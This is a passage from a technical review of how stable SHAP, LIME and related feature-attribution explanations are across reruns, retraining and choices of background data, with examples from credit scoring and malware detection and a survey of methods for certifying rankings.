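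Features far from the cutoff can have large errors without affecting the list. In a credit-data example from *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023), one of the top four features had a highly variable estimate, but its weight was so far above the others that its place in the list was clear long before the weight itself was precise. The method therefore uses only the overlap between confidence intervals on either side of the cutoff. It accepts the list if the highest upper limit outside it exceeds the lowest lower limit inside it by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

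Suppose the features on either side of the cutoff have weights of 0.100 and 0.099. Based on ordinary 95% intervals, the omitted feature's weight could exceed the listed one's by about 0.003. An analyst who tolerates an excess of 0.005 could accept a list with either feature. Two lists can therefore differ and both be good enough, provided the report on the alarm doesn't treat the omitted feature as unimportant.

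The gaps between weights probably also explain why rankings are least stable in the middle. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP ranked the most and least important variables more reliably than the moderately important ones when the background sample changed. Large gaps would keep the top features in order. At the bottom, features that the model barely uses have small weights but also small errors, which may be why their ranks change less.

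### Repeated runs on credit, income and health data

Hwang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of this effect. They used two datasets on credit, one on income, and one on diabetes, each with 8 to 16 features. Because these datasets have few features and do not come from security, the percentages do not carry over to malware detectors, although the reasons for the rank changes should. They trained five types of model on each dataset, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They ran KernelSHAP five times on each test input, with 100 background rows per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

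Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately. On the two small datasets, with fewer than 1,000 rows, changing the training seed generally altered explanations more than changing the explainer's seed. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each, the explainer's seed had the larger effect. A possible reason is that more training data leads to more similar models, but Hwang and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. Because the explainer's seed does not fully control KernelSHAP's choice of coalitions, some of the differences measured between training seeds may also come from the explainer.

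To judge whether a difference between two explanations was large, they compared it with a randomised baseline. For the Euclidean distance, the baseline divides a total weight of $T=0.4$ at random among the features, with feature $i$ receiving an average share $a_i$. The typical distance between two such random explanations is

$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_i a_i^2\Bigr)}$$

where a higher $\kappa$ makes the random explanations more alike. On average, a leading group of about a third of the features receives 60–80% of the total, split equally, and the other features split the rest. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which shuffles a common ranking at random and multiplies the probability of a result by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5 for every pair of features in reversed order. Two explanations count as different if their distance exceeds the lowest baseline in the range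 of parameters tested.

With the FT-Transformer and randomly drawn background rows, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Features | Euclidean distance above baseline | Top-3 distance above baseline | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | About 0% | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | About 0% | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | About 0% | 24% | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | About 0% | 49% | 42.9% |

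The percentages are shares of all pairs of runs on the same input. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, the top feature changed at least once in five runs for 67.7% of applicants. If a lender gave the top feature as the main reason for a refusal, most applicants could have received a different main reason for the same decision, depending on the run.

### How strict the baselines are

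The contrast between 0% and 49% comes partly from the thresholds. For the top three features, the Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on how many features differ. The baseline is below 0.5 on all four datasets (0.298 for German Credit), so any change in the set exceeds it. The 49% therefore means that the set of top three features differed in 49% of run pairs. Two random sets of three from ten features would differ 99% of the time.

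The Euclidean threshold is much more lenient. With the published parameters, it is about 0.125 for ten features. If the absolute attributions of an explanation add up to 0.06 in both runs, the distance between them can be at most 0.12, which is below the threshold even if every sign reverses. Hwang and colleagues found that no comparisons on Give Me Some Credit exceeded the threshold, even with 25 background rows, when the sampling error should be about twice as large as with 100. On ACS Income, also with 25 rows, up to 32% did. A result of 0% is therefore weak evidence that the weights were accurate.

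One German Credit applicant shows what the Euclidean threshold can miss. The model gave a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk, and all ten pairs of runs had different top-three sets:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
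| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

This case is extreme, because the median applicant in this dataset had three features that each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The attribution for existing credits varied by a factor of about 20, so the ranking change here was not caused by tiny movements between near-equal weights. Even so, a change of 0.080 in one weight is well below the Euclidean threshold of about 0.13 for 16 features.

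The published security measurements can't separate these two causes either, because Warnecke and colleagues reported how much the feature lists overlapped between runs but not how much the weights varied. Their feature-removal tests suggest that near-equal weights may explain why LIME's lists changed on the vulnerability detector, where the listed tokens were still relevant, but not on DAMD, where the lists missed the important instructions.

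### The size and choice of the background

Larger backgrounds made the rankings more stable. With the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Using 16 times as many rows cut the sampling error to a quarter and removed about three fifths of the disagreement. On Diabetes, the disagreement fell to about 0% with all 313 training rows, as expected when every run uses the same rows and scores every coalition. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks when the background contained all the training rows, probably because KernelSHAP could not score every coalition and had to sample them.

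Choosing the rows more carefully helped less consistently. Compress Then Explain (CTE) selects a small set of rows that closely matches the distribution of the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of run pairs in which the leading feature changed from 42.9% to 32.0%. On the two small datasets, that share rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.9% on German Credit and from 5.9% to 7.3% on Diabetes. Drawing equal numbers of rows from five bands of predicted probability also left substantial disagreement.

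K-Means, which replaces the data with 100 cluster centres, gave much more repeatable explanations. But they were often different from those that the full training data would give. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the K-Means explanation had a different top three from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons. The figure was 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE. Across all the models, the K-Means explanations were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data ones by Euclidean distance as those from random rows. (The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison, because some of the neural networks produced different outputs in the two sets of runs.)

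The K-Means explanations estimate a different target, so they are not wrong. But in this experiment, someone who chose K-Means only to make the top three features repeatable would usually have got a different top three from the one the full data supports.

### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions had less stable rankings for several types of model.

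They suggest that the attributions of such predictions are small and close together. Only 6.7% of people in this dataset fell seriously behind on payments. If a model gives an applicant a risk of 3% and the average is about 7%, the attributions of the ten features add up to only about −0.04, so the gaps between them are likely to be tiny. A file that a detector confidently scores as benign could have the same problem if most of the background files are benign too. With that background, the attributions for a high malware score add up to a much larger total, although the German Credit applicant shows that this does not ensure a stable list.

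### A dataset with more features

Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, which is closer to the PDF detector's feature count. They set KernelSHAP to keep ten features with non-zero attributions. The top feature differed in 34–38% of run pairs, depending on the network and the background method, and the top three differed in 78–84%.

The average Jaccard similarity of the ten selected features was between 0.34 and 0.36, or a mean overlap of at most about 0.53. This is broadly similar to KernelSHAP's top-ten overlap of 0.411 on the PDF detector, despite the different subject. When the top three differed, 64–78% of the comparisons involved a feature that the other run had dropped, and 86–89% involved one that both runs kept but ranked differently. The selection step and the ranking both contributed, often in the same comparison. The experiment doesn't show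 that the larger number of features caused the instability, because the data, the models and the selection step also differed from those in the main tests.

### When rankings are more stable than weights

Patel (2026) found much more stable rankings in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, which explains 120 predictions of a random forest on census data with 12 features. Between repeated runs, the median rank correlation was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means the same order. The median top-3 overlap was 1.00 for both.

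The difference from Hwang and colleagues comes partly from the summary statistic. A median of 1.00 requires only that at least half of the comparisons have identical top-three sets, which was also true of every dataset in the FT-Transformer results above. Patel also appears to have kept the same 40 background rows in every KernelSHAP run and changed only the coalitions. Sampling 1,500 of the 4,096 coalitions left little randomness.

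In the same study, Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equal-width ranges and left the forest unchanged. The median change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age was 59 times its variation between runs, but the median rank correlation with the original explanation was 0.979, and the median top-3 overlap stayed at 1.00. These changes came from altering the input rather than from run-to-run instability, but they show that rankings do not always change more than weights. If the leading features' weights are far enough apart, one weight can change considerably without changing the list of top features.

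### Signs

Anyone who uses an explanation to decide which features to add or remove, as some attack studies do, needs the signs more than the exact order. A run gives a feature the wrong sign when its error is larger than the true weight $\phi$ and in the opposite direction, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\phi|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The gap to other features plays no part. With an error of $\sigma=0.001$, the probabilities are:

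| True weight | Runs with the wrong sign | Pairs of runs that disagree on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 0.003 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 42% | 49% |

Both features in the opening example therefore have reliable signs, although their order differs between two runs 36% of the time. Determining their order takes about 20,000 times as many samples as determining either sign with the same reliability. Similarly, all the attributions in the German Credit applicant's table appear to be positive in every run, although the ranks ranged from 1 to 11.

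A feature's high rank in one run doesn't show that its sign is reliable, because the formula requires the true weight and a run provides only an estimate. Suppose 135 features all have a true weight of zero. The largest estimate in a run will typically be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Putting it into the formula gives a 0.3% chance of a wrong sign, but that feature's estimated weight is equally likely to be positive or negative in the next run. The analyst can avoid this mistake by choosing features from one run and checking their signs in another.

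A large true weight protects a feature from changes in sign and rank only if its estimates average close to that weight, and they may not when there are fewer samples than features. In the earlier example with two copies of the toy app, ridge regression gave the address the wrong sign for two of the three pairs of copies, and the address's average weight was 0.01 instead of 0.20. On DAMD, even an instruction with a large effect could get either sign for the same reason.

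## Changes caused by retraining, feature redundancy and reference data

An explainer without any random error can still give the same file different attributions after someone retrains the detector, adds redundant features or changes the background data. Neither drawing more samples nor fixing the explainer's seed prevents these changes.

### Retrained forests for Android malware

To test stability, Fan and colleagues trained forests with 98 to 101 trees each on 295 features of Android apps, mostly API calls that scientific papers had linked to malware. The overlap between LIME's explanations of different forests reached about 0.85 on several datasets, as did SHAP's when the task was to name the malware family. LEMNA's overlap averaged below 0.4, and its top-ten lists for two forests typically shared fewer than three features.

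LORE, an explainer that fits a decision tree to perturbed copies of the input and returns an if-then rule, also did badly. For one app from the GoldDream family, its rules for the four forests had an average overlap of 0.186. The rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app not call `sendTextMessage`, and the rule for the 100-tree forest required that it does. The app was the same both times, so it must fail one of these conditions. Retraining alone cannot explain this, because a rule that covers the app should contain only conditions the app meets. Either LORE extracted a rule that does not fit the app, or the published example has a mistake.

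LIME's 0.85 comes from comparing different forests, so it normally reflects sampling noise as well as retraining. Suppose a feature enters the top ten with probability $p$ for one forest and $q$ for another. Both lists contain it with probability $pq$, while two runs on the same forest both contain it with an average probability of $(p^2+q^2)/2$, which is never smaller. LIME's run-to-run overlap on these forests was therefore probably at least 0.85. Warnecke and colleagues measured only 0.480 when they reran LIME on one fixed Android detector, but this does not mean that resampling disturbs LIME more than retraining does. The lower score on their network must come from other differences between the studies, such as the type of model, the number of features and LIME's settings.

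Fan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the explainers, because the forests were about equally accurate and had the same top ten features by information gain. But that ranking covers the whole dataset, so two forests could share it and still classify a particular app for different reasons. They also point to LEMNA's random starting values and report that two LORE runs on the same model differ considerably, but they give no scores for reruns. One could use such scores to separate the explainer's randomness from the effect of the model, as Hwang and colleagues later tried to do.

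Fan and colleagues repeated the test with four 100-tree forests that differed only in their training seed, and got similar scores. The repeat adds little if the forests in the main test also consisted entirely of new trees. That seems likely, because their rankings by information gain differed about as much as those of the reseeded forests.

Another of their comparisons is closer to rerunning the explainer on a fixed model. For support vector machines, they varied only the stopping tolerance for training, from $10^{-7}$ to $4\times10^{-7}$, which should barely change the trained model. LIME and SHAP were much more stable on these models than on neural networks trained for 98 to 101 iterations. Retraining may therefore have contributed to the instability on the networks, although sampling noise can also differ between types of model.

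### Deterministic explainers after retraining

With a deterministic explainer, any change after retraining comes from the model. Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, measured such changes in classifiers for domain names that malware generates to contact its operator. They trained the same type of network four times, each time on a different three quarters of the data, so any two networks shared two thirds of their training examples. They explained the four networks' classifications of about 1.2 million other domains. For every character in a domain, they calculated the standard deviation of its relevance across the four networks, then averaged the results.

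| Explainer | Variation between networks | Fidelity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor (similar to LRP) | 0.081 | 0.131 |
| LRP with the z+ rule | 0.104 | 0.156 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.182 | 0.128 |
| Gradients | 0.282 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.328 | 0.204 |

The fidelity score comes from a feature-removal test like that of Warnecke and colleagues. Some of SmoothGrad's variation may come from its random noise, but for the other four methods in the table, all of the variation comes from the networks. The networks performed almost equally well, with a standard deviation of only 0.006 in F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

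Drichel and Meyer care about this property because detectors need updates, for example to cover a new malware family. An update that changes the explanations of familiar domains may confuse analysts.

The explainer with the least variation is not necessarily the best. Integrated Gradients had the best fidelity score in the table, but its explanations changed about twice as much as those of Deep Taylor. Drichel and Meyer suggest that several combinations of characters may predict the same class equally well. If the four networks learned different combinations, faithful explanations must differ between them. An explainer whose output hardly depended on the network's weights would also show little variation. The variation scores are in units of relevance, so they can't be compared with top-k overlaps. Comparing the scores of different explainers also assumes that their relevance values have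 similar scales.

Similar accuracy gives no assurance that two networks have similar gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have unrelated gradients. Take a classifier that labels inputs by the sign of $h(x)$, and any smooth enough function $g$ whose values stay between $-C$ and $C$. Now build a second classifier:

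$$\hat h(x)=\begin{cases}g(x)+2C & \text{where } h(x)>0\\ g(x)-2C & \text{where } h(x)<0\end{cases}$$

This function has the same sign as $h$ everywhere, so it assigns the same labels. Adding a constant does not change the gradient, so its gradients are those of $g$, which can be anything, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary, where the function has to pass through zero. The theorem depends on comparing only labels, since two detectors that gave every possible input the same score would also have the same gradients.

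The same problem occurs in trained networks. Black and colleagues compared the gradients of 24 networks that differed only in their training seed. As a baseline, they compared one network's explanations of different records.

| Dataset | Top-5 overlap, same record and different networks | Top-5 overlap, different records and same network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 |
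| Warfarin (dosing) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 |

On the Seizure data, the networks were about 97% accurate, but two networks' explanations of the same record had no more in common than one network's explanations of two unrelated records. The German Credit result is less clear because at least two of the networks also disagreed about the label for 57% of the test records, compared with only 6% on Seizure. Overlap between explanations remained low when the training sets differed by a single example, at 0.49 on German Credit and 0.25 on Seizure.

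None of these datasets comes from security, and all the explanations are plain gradients, which also varied more than most methods in Drichel and Meyer's test. The figures may therefore overstate the problem for Integrated Gradients or LRP on a malware detector. If an explanation changes after an update, the old one was not necessarily wrong, because each may correctly describe the version of the detector in use at the time.

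### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Even for a single trained model, Shapley values depend on the distribution from which the explainer fills in absent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two main choices. Interventional SHAP fills in absent features from background files, regardless of the values that are present. Conditional SHAP averages only over files that match the explained file on the features that are present:

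$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S,Z_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, and $Z$ and $X$ are random files from the reference data. Each choice defines a different game over the features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two games agree in general only if the features are independent.

Suppose a detector scores an app 0.65 if it contains a suspicious network address and 0.05 if it does not. The app under analysis contains the address and has permission to send text messages, which the detector ignores. An analyst can choose between two collections of reference apps. In both, 10% of the apps contain the address, so the average score is 0.11, and the explainer divides the difference of 0.54 between the app's score and this average among the features. In collection A, half of the apps with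 the permission contain the address. Collection B includes many ordinary messaging apps, so only 2% of the apps with the permission contain the address.

| Feature | Interventional, either collection | Conditional, collection A | Conditional, collection B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.564 |
| Permission (unused) | 0 | 0.12 | −0.024 |

All three explanations are exact, and the attributions in each add up to 0.54. The permission's conditional attribution in collection A is its average effect over the two orders in which the permission and the address can be added. Adding the permission first raises the expected score by 0.24, from 0.11 to 0.35, because half of the apps with the permission contain the address. Adding it second changes nothing, because the address already determines the score. The average is therefore 0.12.

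### Four lemmas for malware features

Mohseni and colleagues prove four lemmas about these games and apply them to features of Windows executables. One generalises the calculation for the permission. If a classifier's score $g(B)$ depends on a feature $B$ and ignores a feature $R$, the conditional attribution of $R$ is

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

The unused feature therefore gets a nonzero attribution whenever its value changes the expected score. It also follows that the sign of $\phi_R$ depends on the reference data. For the same detector and file, $R$ can have a positive attribution with one reference dataset and a negative one with another, as in the table above.

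Both effects were known outside security. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which the model's score equals the value of one binary feature, and a second feature, which the model does not use, matches the first with probability $p$. If both features are 1, the unused feature has an interventional attribution of 0, but its conditional attribution is $\tfrac12(p-\tfrac12)$, which is 0.20 for $p=0.9$ and −0.20 for $p=0.1$.

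The redundancy lemma covers $m$ features that all carry the same information, of which the classifier uses only one. Packing, for instance, may affect a file's entropy, its byte frequencies and its section headers. In the lemma's idealised case, any one of the features reveals the others completely. Whichever arrives first then moves the expected score all the way from the average to its final value, and the others add nothing. Each of them arrives first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets

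$$\phi_j=\frac{g-\mathbb{E}[g]}{m}$$

where $g$ is the file's score. With one exact copy of the address feature, the address and its copy would each get 0.27. With nine copies, all ten features would get 0.054, and a used feature with an attribution of 0.06 would rank above all of them. Because the ten attributions are exactly equal, a sampling explainer would also rank these features in a different order from run to run.

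Sparse reference data can have the same effect without duplicated features. Suppose the explained file is in the reference data and each of its values, such as its exact size, occurs there only once. Any single value then identifies the file, so an estimate based on exact matches gives every feature an equal share of the credit, no matter how little the detector uses it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that conditional SHAP is highly sensitive to sparse data and can give counterintuitive results. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, in practice, software has to approximate the conditional distribution. The result therefore also depends on the approximation.

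The remaining lemma concerns interventional SHAP, which combines values from different files. If the feature groups depend on each other, the combined inputs are distributed differently from real files. The proof uses the mutual information between the groups, which is zero only if they are independent.

The lemma is correct but does not prove Mohseni and colleagues' stronger conclusion that no real executable would have such combinations of values. If two features are only weakly correlated, interventional SHAP may produce some combinations too often and others too rarely, even though all of them occur in real files. For some features, however, the stronger conclusion clearly holds. EMBER's 256 byte frequencies must add to 1, but they usually will not if an explainer takes half from one file and half from another.

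Mohseni and colleagues also measured dependence between feature groups in three collections of Windows files. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte frequencies, byte entropy and string features were correlated with each other, which supports the lemma's assumption. For EMBER-2024, they reported the information that pairs of groups provide together beyond what each provides alone, with the highest values around 0.20 bits. This does not test the assumption, because two independent features can have a strong joint effect. The call and the permission in the earlier toy detector would have a joint effect even if they occurred independently in the data.

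### The duplicate-feature test on EMBER-2018

Mohseni and colleagues tested the redundancy lemma by adding exact copies of features to the EMBER-2018 data and measuring how much SHAP attribution the originals lost in two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost. When 20 features each have one copy, the lemma predicts a 50% loss. In the LightGBM detector, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, and the copies received 2.262.

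As the number of added copies increased from 0 to 100, feature groups generally lost credit, though accuracy did not change. With LightGBM, the loss levelled off between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. With XGBoost, the mean loss was 37.9% and the median 28.9%, but the results were erratic, with some feature groups losing more than 80% of their credit and others occasionally gaining some.

Mohseni and colleagues almost certainly refitted the detectors after adding the copies, judging by how they explain their results. They do not report refitting; they say they kept the detectors fixed and conclude that the explanation process alone caused these shifts. But they explain the plateau by saying that LightGBM's trees use additional copies in few or no splits, and they attribute XGBoost's erratic results to how it selects splits and breaks ties between duplicates. Trees acquire their splits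 during training, so a detector trained before the copies existed could not use any of them.

The SHAP variant also matters, but the paper does not name the one used in its experiments. It was most likely TreeSHAP, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes implements the interventional game. In that game, copied features that a fixed detector ignores get exactly zero attribution, and the originals lose none. TreeSHAP's other common mode, which uses the training counts stored in the trees instead of background data, also gives zero attribution to a feature that no tree uses. For a fixed detector, a 49.5% loss would require an explainer that estimates how features depend on each other, and the paper does not describe one.

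Refitting is a simpler explanation. An exact copy allows the same splits as the original, so training has to choose between them. If it chooses each about half the time, the new detector uses both, and even interventional SHAP will divide the credit about equally. The copies' attributions then correctly describe a detector that depends on them. Refitting is also consistent with the plateau, whereas the lemma would predict a 99% loss with 100 copies if the additional columns copied the same features.

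The near-perfect match with 50% is also weaker evidence for the lemma than it appears, because the lemma assumes that the score depends on only one of the original features, whereas a real detector combines many. In the toy detector, if the features are independent and rare in the reference data, the call's conditional attribution is about 0.30 without a copy. With one exact copy, the call and its copy would get about 0.10 each, so the call would lose two thirds of its attribution instead of the half that the lemma predicts. The permission's attribution would rise from about 0.40 to 0.50.

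The claim that the detectors stayed fixed therefore does not seem to hold, and the experiment cannot isolate the explanation process. Unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the detectors stayed fixed, since Black and colleagues' theorem shows that even identical labels do not imply similar models. The lemmas are unaffected because they are mathematical results about a fixed classifier. The experiment still shows that redundant features can greatly change a retrained detector's explanations while its accuracy stays the same. To test the lemmas, one could keep the trained detector, add copies of features as columns that it ignores, and compute both kinds of SHAP. Interventional SHAP should give the original features the same attributions as before, and an accurate conditional explainer should give each copy the same attribution as its original.

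### Changing the question

The two games can give different attributions without either being wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between them depends on whether the goal is to understand the model or the relationships in the data. They recommend interventional SHAP for a bank customer who wants to know what would change a credit decision. In their test on loan data, they replaced each applicant's features with the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for the logistic regression they used, because a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the change in log-odds from replacing it with its average.

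Conditional SHAP did better when the aim was to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso model to predict it. The lasso tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others, so some relevant genes may not appear in the model. Conditional SHAP gives these genes some credit because they correlate with genes the model uses, and its ranking recovered more of the 40. Mohseni and colleagues treat credit for unused features as a failure, but it was an advantage here. Conditional SHAP also gave some credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not use it. Chen and colleagues suggest using this property to check whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

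*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction between explaining a model and exploring data. This distinction favours interventional SHAP for an analyst who wants to know why a particular detector flagged a file. Someone studying which properties tend to occur together in a malware family may prefer conditional SHAP.

Changing the background data can also change what an attribution measures, even when the attribution method stays the same. Suppose a linear detector adds 0.10 to the score for each unit of a section's entropy, and a file's section has an entropy of 6.5. If the average is 5.5 in benign files and 7.2 in malware, the interventional attribution is +0.10 against a benign background and −0.07 against a malicious one. Both signs are correct, because the entropy is high for a benign file and low for malware. In a linear detector, this reversal cannot happen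 for on/off features such as Drebin's strings, because the attribution of a feature that is present has the same sign as its weight, or is zero if every background file also has the feature.

Some critics think that this defence leaves problems in both games. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that conditional SHAP requires an additional model of how features are related, while interventional SHAP evaluates the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. A poor estimate of the conditional distribution is still an error even if the analyst chose the right game for the question.

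Mohseni and colleagues also accept that SHAP values are valid for a given game. Their main objection is that neither game explains malicious behaviour, so an analyst needs other evidence to connect a high attribution to what the file does. The reply does not answer that objection or account for the shifts in the EMBER-2018 test, which apparently came from a change in the detector rather than a change of question.

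## Methods for making explanations more stable

Let $\phi^*$ be the correct attributions for an analyst's question, and let $\hat\phi$ be the attributions from one run. The average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi^*\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]\rVert^2$$

The last term, the variance, is the run-to-run instability. The term before it is the squared bias, where the bias is the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many runs. Most remedies reduce or measure the variance. Rerunning an explainer does not reveal the bias, and some remedies lower the variance by increasing the bias.

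### More samples and more runs

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, but halving the spread of the weights takes four times as many. Averaging several runs is as precise as one long run with the same total number of samples, if each run's estimate is itself a plain average. For example, the average of twenty Shapley estimates from 500 random feature orders each is as precise as one estimate from 10,000 orders, and the separate estimates also show how much the weights vary.

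Splitting the samples across runs is riskier with a regression. If each run has too few samples to determine the weights, the average over runs is also biased, as it was for the address in the earlier example with two copies per run. The lasso has a milder version of this problem, since a feature that gets a weight of 0.04 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest averages 0.02. It is therefore better to give each run enough samples to determine the weights before using the remaining samples for more runs.

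Hwang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP took about 24 hours to explain predictions for 9,000 loan applicants on one graphics processor, with up to 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. That is just under ten seconds per applicant, so 20 runs on one file would take about three minutes with a similar model. Those runs would need about two million model evaluations, which a detector's owner can do but someone querying a remote scanner probably cannot.

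### Credible intervals from a single run

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the uncertainty in feature weights without rerunning the explainer. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, use a Bayesian version of the regression in LIME and KernelSHAP. They update a prior distribution over the weights with the sampled scores and report a credible interval for each weight. The central weights are the same as those of LIME and KernelSHAP, so the rankings are no more stable, but an analyst can see from overlapping intervals that the order of two features is uncertain.

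Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by checking how often a 95% interval computed from 100 samples contained the weight estimated from 10,000 samples. Depending on the data, it did so 91.4–97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9–98.4% for BayesSHAP. In the worst case, 12.1% of the intervals did not contain the weight, more than twice the expected 5%.

The intervals are likely to do much worse when there are fewer samples than features. Their width depends on how closely the linear fit matches the scores, and with so few samples the fit can be nearly perfect even when the weights are wrong. The Android detector that reads every instruction is one such case.

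The same calculation gives the number of further samples needed for a chosen precision:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

Here $S$ is the number of samples in a pilot run, $s^2$ is the mean weighted squared error of the fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average sample weight, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals. The paper calls $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. A linear fit to the toy detector misses every score by 0.15, so $s^2=0.0225$ with equal sample weights. Estimating the fit's weights to within 0.01 then takes about 3,460 samples, or 3,260 more than a pilot run of 200.

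For images of the digit 4, the estimated number of samples needed ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels of certainty. A fixed number of samples will therefore be more than some inputs need and too few for others. Slack and colleagues also report a 53% average gain in stability, but they measured it by altering the inputs slightly, so it shows robustness to input changes rather than run-to-run stability.

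### Sampling until the selection settles

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the explainer choose its own sample size. When LIME selects features with the lasso, it adds them one at a time, each time taking the feature that correlates most strongly with what the fit has not yet explained. S-LIME tests at each step whether the leading feature would still beat the runner-up with new samples. If the p-value $p$ is above the chosen level $\alpha$, S-LIME starts again with a larger sample,

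$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_p$ are the corresponding normal quantiles. If 1,000 samples give $p=0.20$ and the level is 5%, the next attempt uses about 3,800. If they give $p=0.45$, the formula calls for about 171,000. No sample size can separate two features with equal effects, so S-LIME also needs a cap, after which it accepts whichever features lead.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements for each of 24 hours). For two patients, the mean Jaccard similarity of the top five features across runs rose from 0.26 with LIME to 1.0 with S-LIME, and from 0.18 to 0.78. LIME used 1,000 samples and S-LIME used up to 100,000, so this comparison doesn't show how much better S-LIME is than LIME with the same large number of samples. In a breast cancer example where S-LIME could use at most 10,000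 samples, the top four features were the same in every run, but the fifth varied because two candidates had nearly equal effects.

### Certifying a ranking

A feature that comes first in a run may owe its place partly to luck, so an ordinary significance test on the winner is too optimistic. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a test that accounts for this selection. If the runner-up is the closest rival, the test at a 5% error rate comes down to

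$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}>1.96$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard errors. One procedure works down the ranking and stops at the first place it cannot verify. Another tests whether the top $K$ features are the right set, in any order. With estimates of 0.100 and 0.099 and errors of 0.001, the ratio is 0.71, so the order remains unverified. Verifying it would take about 7.7 times as many samples if the true gap is 0.001.

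Goldwasser and Hooker applied these procedures to two Shapley estimators, one of them KernelSHAP, on five datasets with 12 to 30 features. They explained each of 30 inputs per dataset 50 times. The highest error rate for any input stayed within the chosen limit in all 60 settings, but the verified part of a ranking was often short. On the German Credit data with a 5% error limit, the procedure could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

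They also built two explainers that keep sampling until they can verify the top $K$ features. StableSHAP draws new samples only for pairs of features whose order is still unclear. In one census example, the leading feature was so far ahead that it needed only the initial 100 samples. SPRT-SHAP combines KernelSHAP with a sequential test that stays valid however often the program checks the result. An ordinary test would produce too many false findings if the program stopped as soon as a result looked significant.

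SPRT-SHAP, the sequential test, is more cautious than StableSHAP. With a 10% limit, it verified the set of top five features on all five datasets but did not fully verify their order on any of them. StableSHAP verified both the set and the order, with sample budgets similar to the SHAP software's defaults.

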